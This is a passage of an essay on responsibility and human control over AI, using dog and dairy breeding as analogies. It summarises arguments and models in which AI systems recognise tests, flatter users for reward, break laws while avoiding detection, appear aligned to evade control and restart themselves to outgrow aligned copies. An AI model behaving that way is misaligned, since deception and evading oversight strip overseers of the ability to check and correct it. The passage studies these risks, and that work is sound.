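A more demanding standard comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for deaths caused by a machine. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) adapts Fischer and Ravizza's account to such machines and sets two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who helped design or operate it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.

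Under this last requirement, guidance control of an unforeseen side effect is not enough. Until the evidence was available, nobody could trace the decline in dairy fertility to a breeder who understood that selecting for milk might cause it. The first condition excludes other cases, such as a model that flatters users because flattery earned reward. That model responds to what people approve of, not to the reasons its developers had for wanting it to be helpful.

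Even so, the required understanding is of what a system can do, not necessarily how it works. A shepherd can know that her dog will gather sheep, may nip a stranger, and should not be alone with lambs, without knowing any neuroscience. She learned this from the dog's behaviour and from generations of similar dogs. An AI developer could meet the condition in the same way if tests reliably showed what a model can do.

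Behavioural tests are not enough to establish control over present language models, partly because some models can recognise tests. To learn how such a model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, a developer may have to examine its internal computations. The case for understanding the mechanism is therefore strongest where behaviour is not good evidence. Shepherds and the people who bred their dogs have seldom faced that problem.

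### Who sets the goal

Breeders choose which animals to mate, but often have much less choice about what to breed for. Bakewell wanted weight in the joints that fetched the most money. Hazel's selection index takes the economic value of each trait as given. Suppose a breeder gives fertility more weight than farmers will pay for, and her bulls' daughters produce 100 kg less milk than the daughters of competitors' bulls. Farmers who are paid by the litre will buy elsewhere, and the national herd will change as it would have without her.

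Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to restrict AI developers in the same way. On this view, competition determines which traits are selected, even though developers run the selection process. In a story he presents as speculative, companies first check their AI systems' work carefully, then stop after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. They give the systems broader tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it tends to do better and others copy it. Once AI systems develop their successors, people lose influence over those too.

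Fischer and Ravizza's cases show when a developer can deny responsibility because someone else would have built the system anyway. Competitors who would have stepped in but never did are like the idle device in Sam's brain, so they do not reduce the developer's control over what it built. Competitors who are building the same thing at the same time are more like the second gunman in another of the cases, where two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot a president at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed her. Each assassin is at least partly responsible, since otherwise nobody would be. A developer can compare itself to Joan only if others have already created the danger and its own work makes the result less bad. Some developers see themselves this way, but the comparison fails if their work also speeds up the competition.

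Dairy breeding also shows that competitors can change the goal together. When the United States added fertility to its main national index, breeders who used the index began to compete on fertility as well as milk. No single breeder could have made that change. Hendrycks himself proposes regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation, so his argument is better evidence that individual companies lack control than that people collectively lack it. But dairy breeders had good economic reasons to want fertile cows, and it is uncertain how often AI companies will have equally good reasons to want safe systems.

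### When human choices favour helpful AI

If competition selects AI systems, people may still influence which ones succeed. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how much influence would be enough. In the model, copies of an AI system can either spend some of their resources on helping people (aligned behaviour) or use everything to make more copies. Helping people gives no competitive advantage by itself, because systems that don't help also benefit from a thriving human population.

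The advantage comes from failures. Copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop many at once, and people then decide which to restore. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each self-directed copy becomes four between failures and each aligned copy becomes three. A failure then stops them all. If people restore half of each kind, there are two self-directed copies for every original one and 1.5 aligned copies for every original one, so the self-directed kind grows faster. If people restore 60% of the aligned copies and 40% of the self-directed copies, the figures are 1.8 for the aligned kind and 1.6 for the self-directed kind, so the aligned kind grows faster. The two kinds grow equally fast when people restore about 57% of the aligned copies and 43% of the self-directed copies.

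Lo and Zhao's full model, which also allows a system to mix the two behaviours, has a minimum accuracy of this kind. Below it, selection favours no aligned behaviour at all, even if AI systems cannot restore themselves. Selection also stops favouring aligned behaviour when too many copies can restart without help. If 90% of the copies in the simplified example do so and people restore only the aligned ones among the rest, the aligned kind ends with 3 copies and the self-directed kind with 3.6. Even perfect judgement is then not enough, because people decide whether to restore too few of the copies. Fischer and Ravizza's account does not capture this, since an outcome can be sensitive to what people do without being sensitive enough for them to steer it.

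In the model, weak penalties for bad behaviour leave self-directed behaviour advantageous, but very strong ones can make it more advantageous to appear aligned or to evade control. Stricter weeding had a similar result when it left behind the weeds that best mimicked the crop. If people establish aligned behaviour by restricting which systems they deploy, it gradually disappears after they lift the restrictions, unless they keep favouring aligned systems in some other way.

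People may also stop making the effort to judge AI systems accurately. The work takes time and money, but everyone benefits from the results, so each person gains by leaving it to others. Even if those who do it receive some private benefit, the practice survives only when enough people already take part. Dairy farmers had a comparable problem with fertility records, which took each farmer effort to keep and helped everyone who later used the better bulls. National recording schemes were one way of organising that work.

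These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that helping people always reduces an AI system's growth, and Lo and Zhao do not estimate the minimum accuracy for any real system. They also find that selection can favour some aligned behaviour, but not enough for people to survive. The danger is smaller while AI systems cannot restore themselves, because a shrinking human population then restores fewer of them, and their harmful influence also declines.
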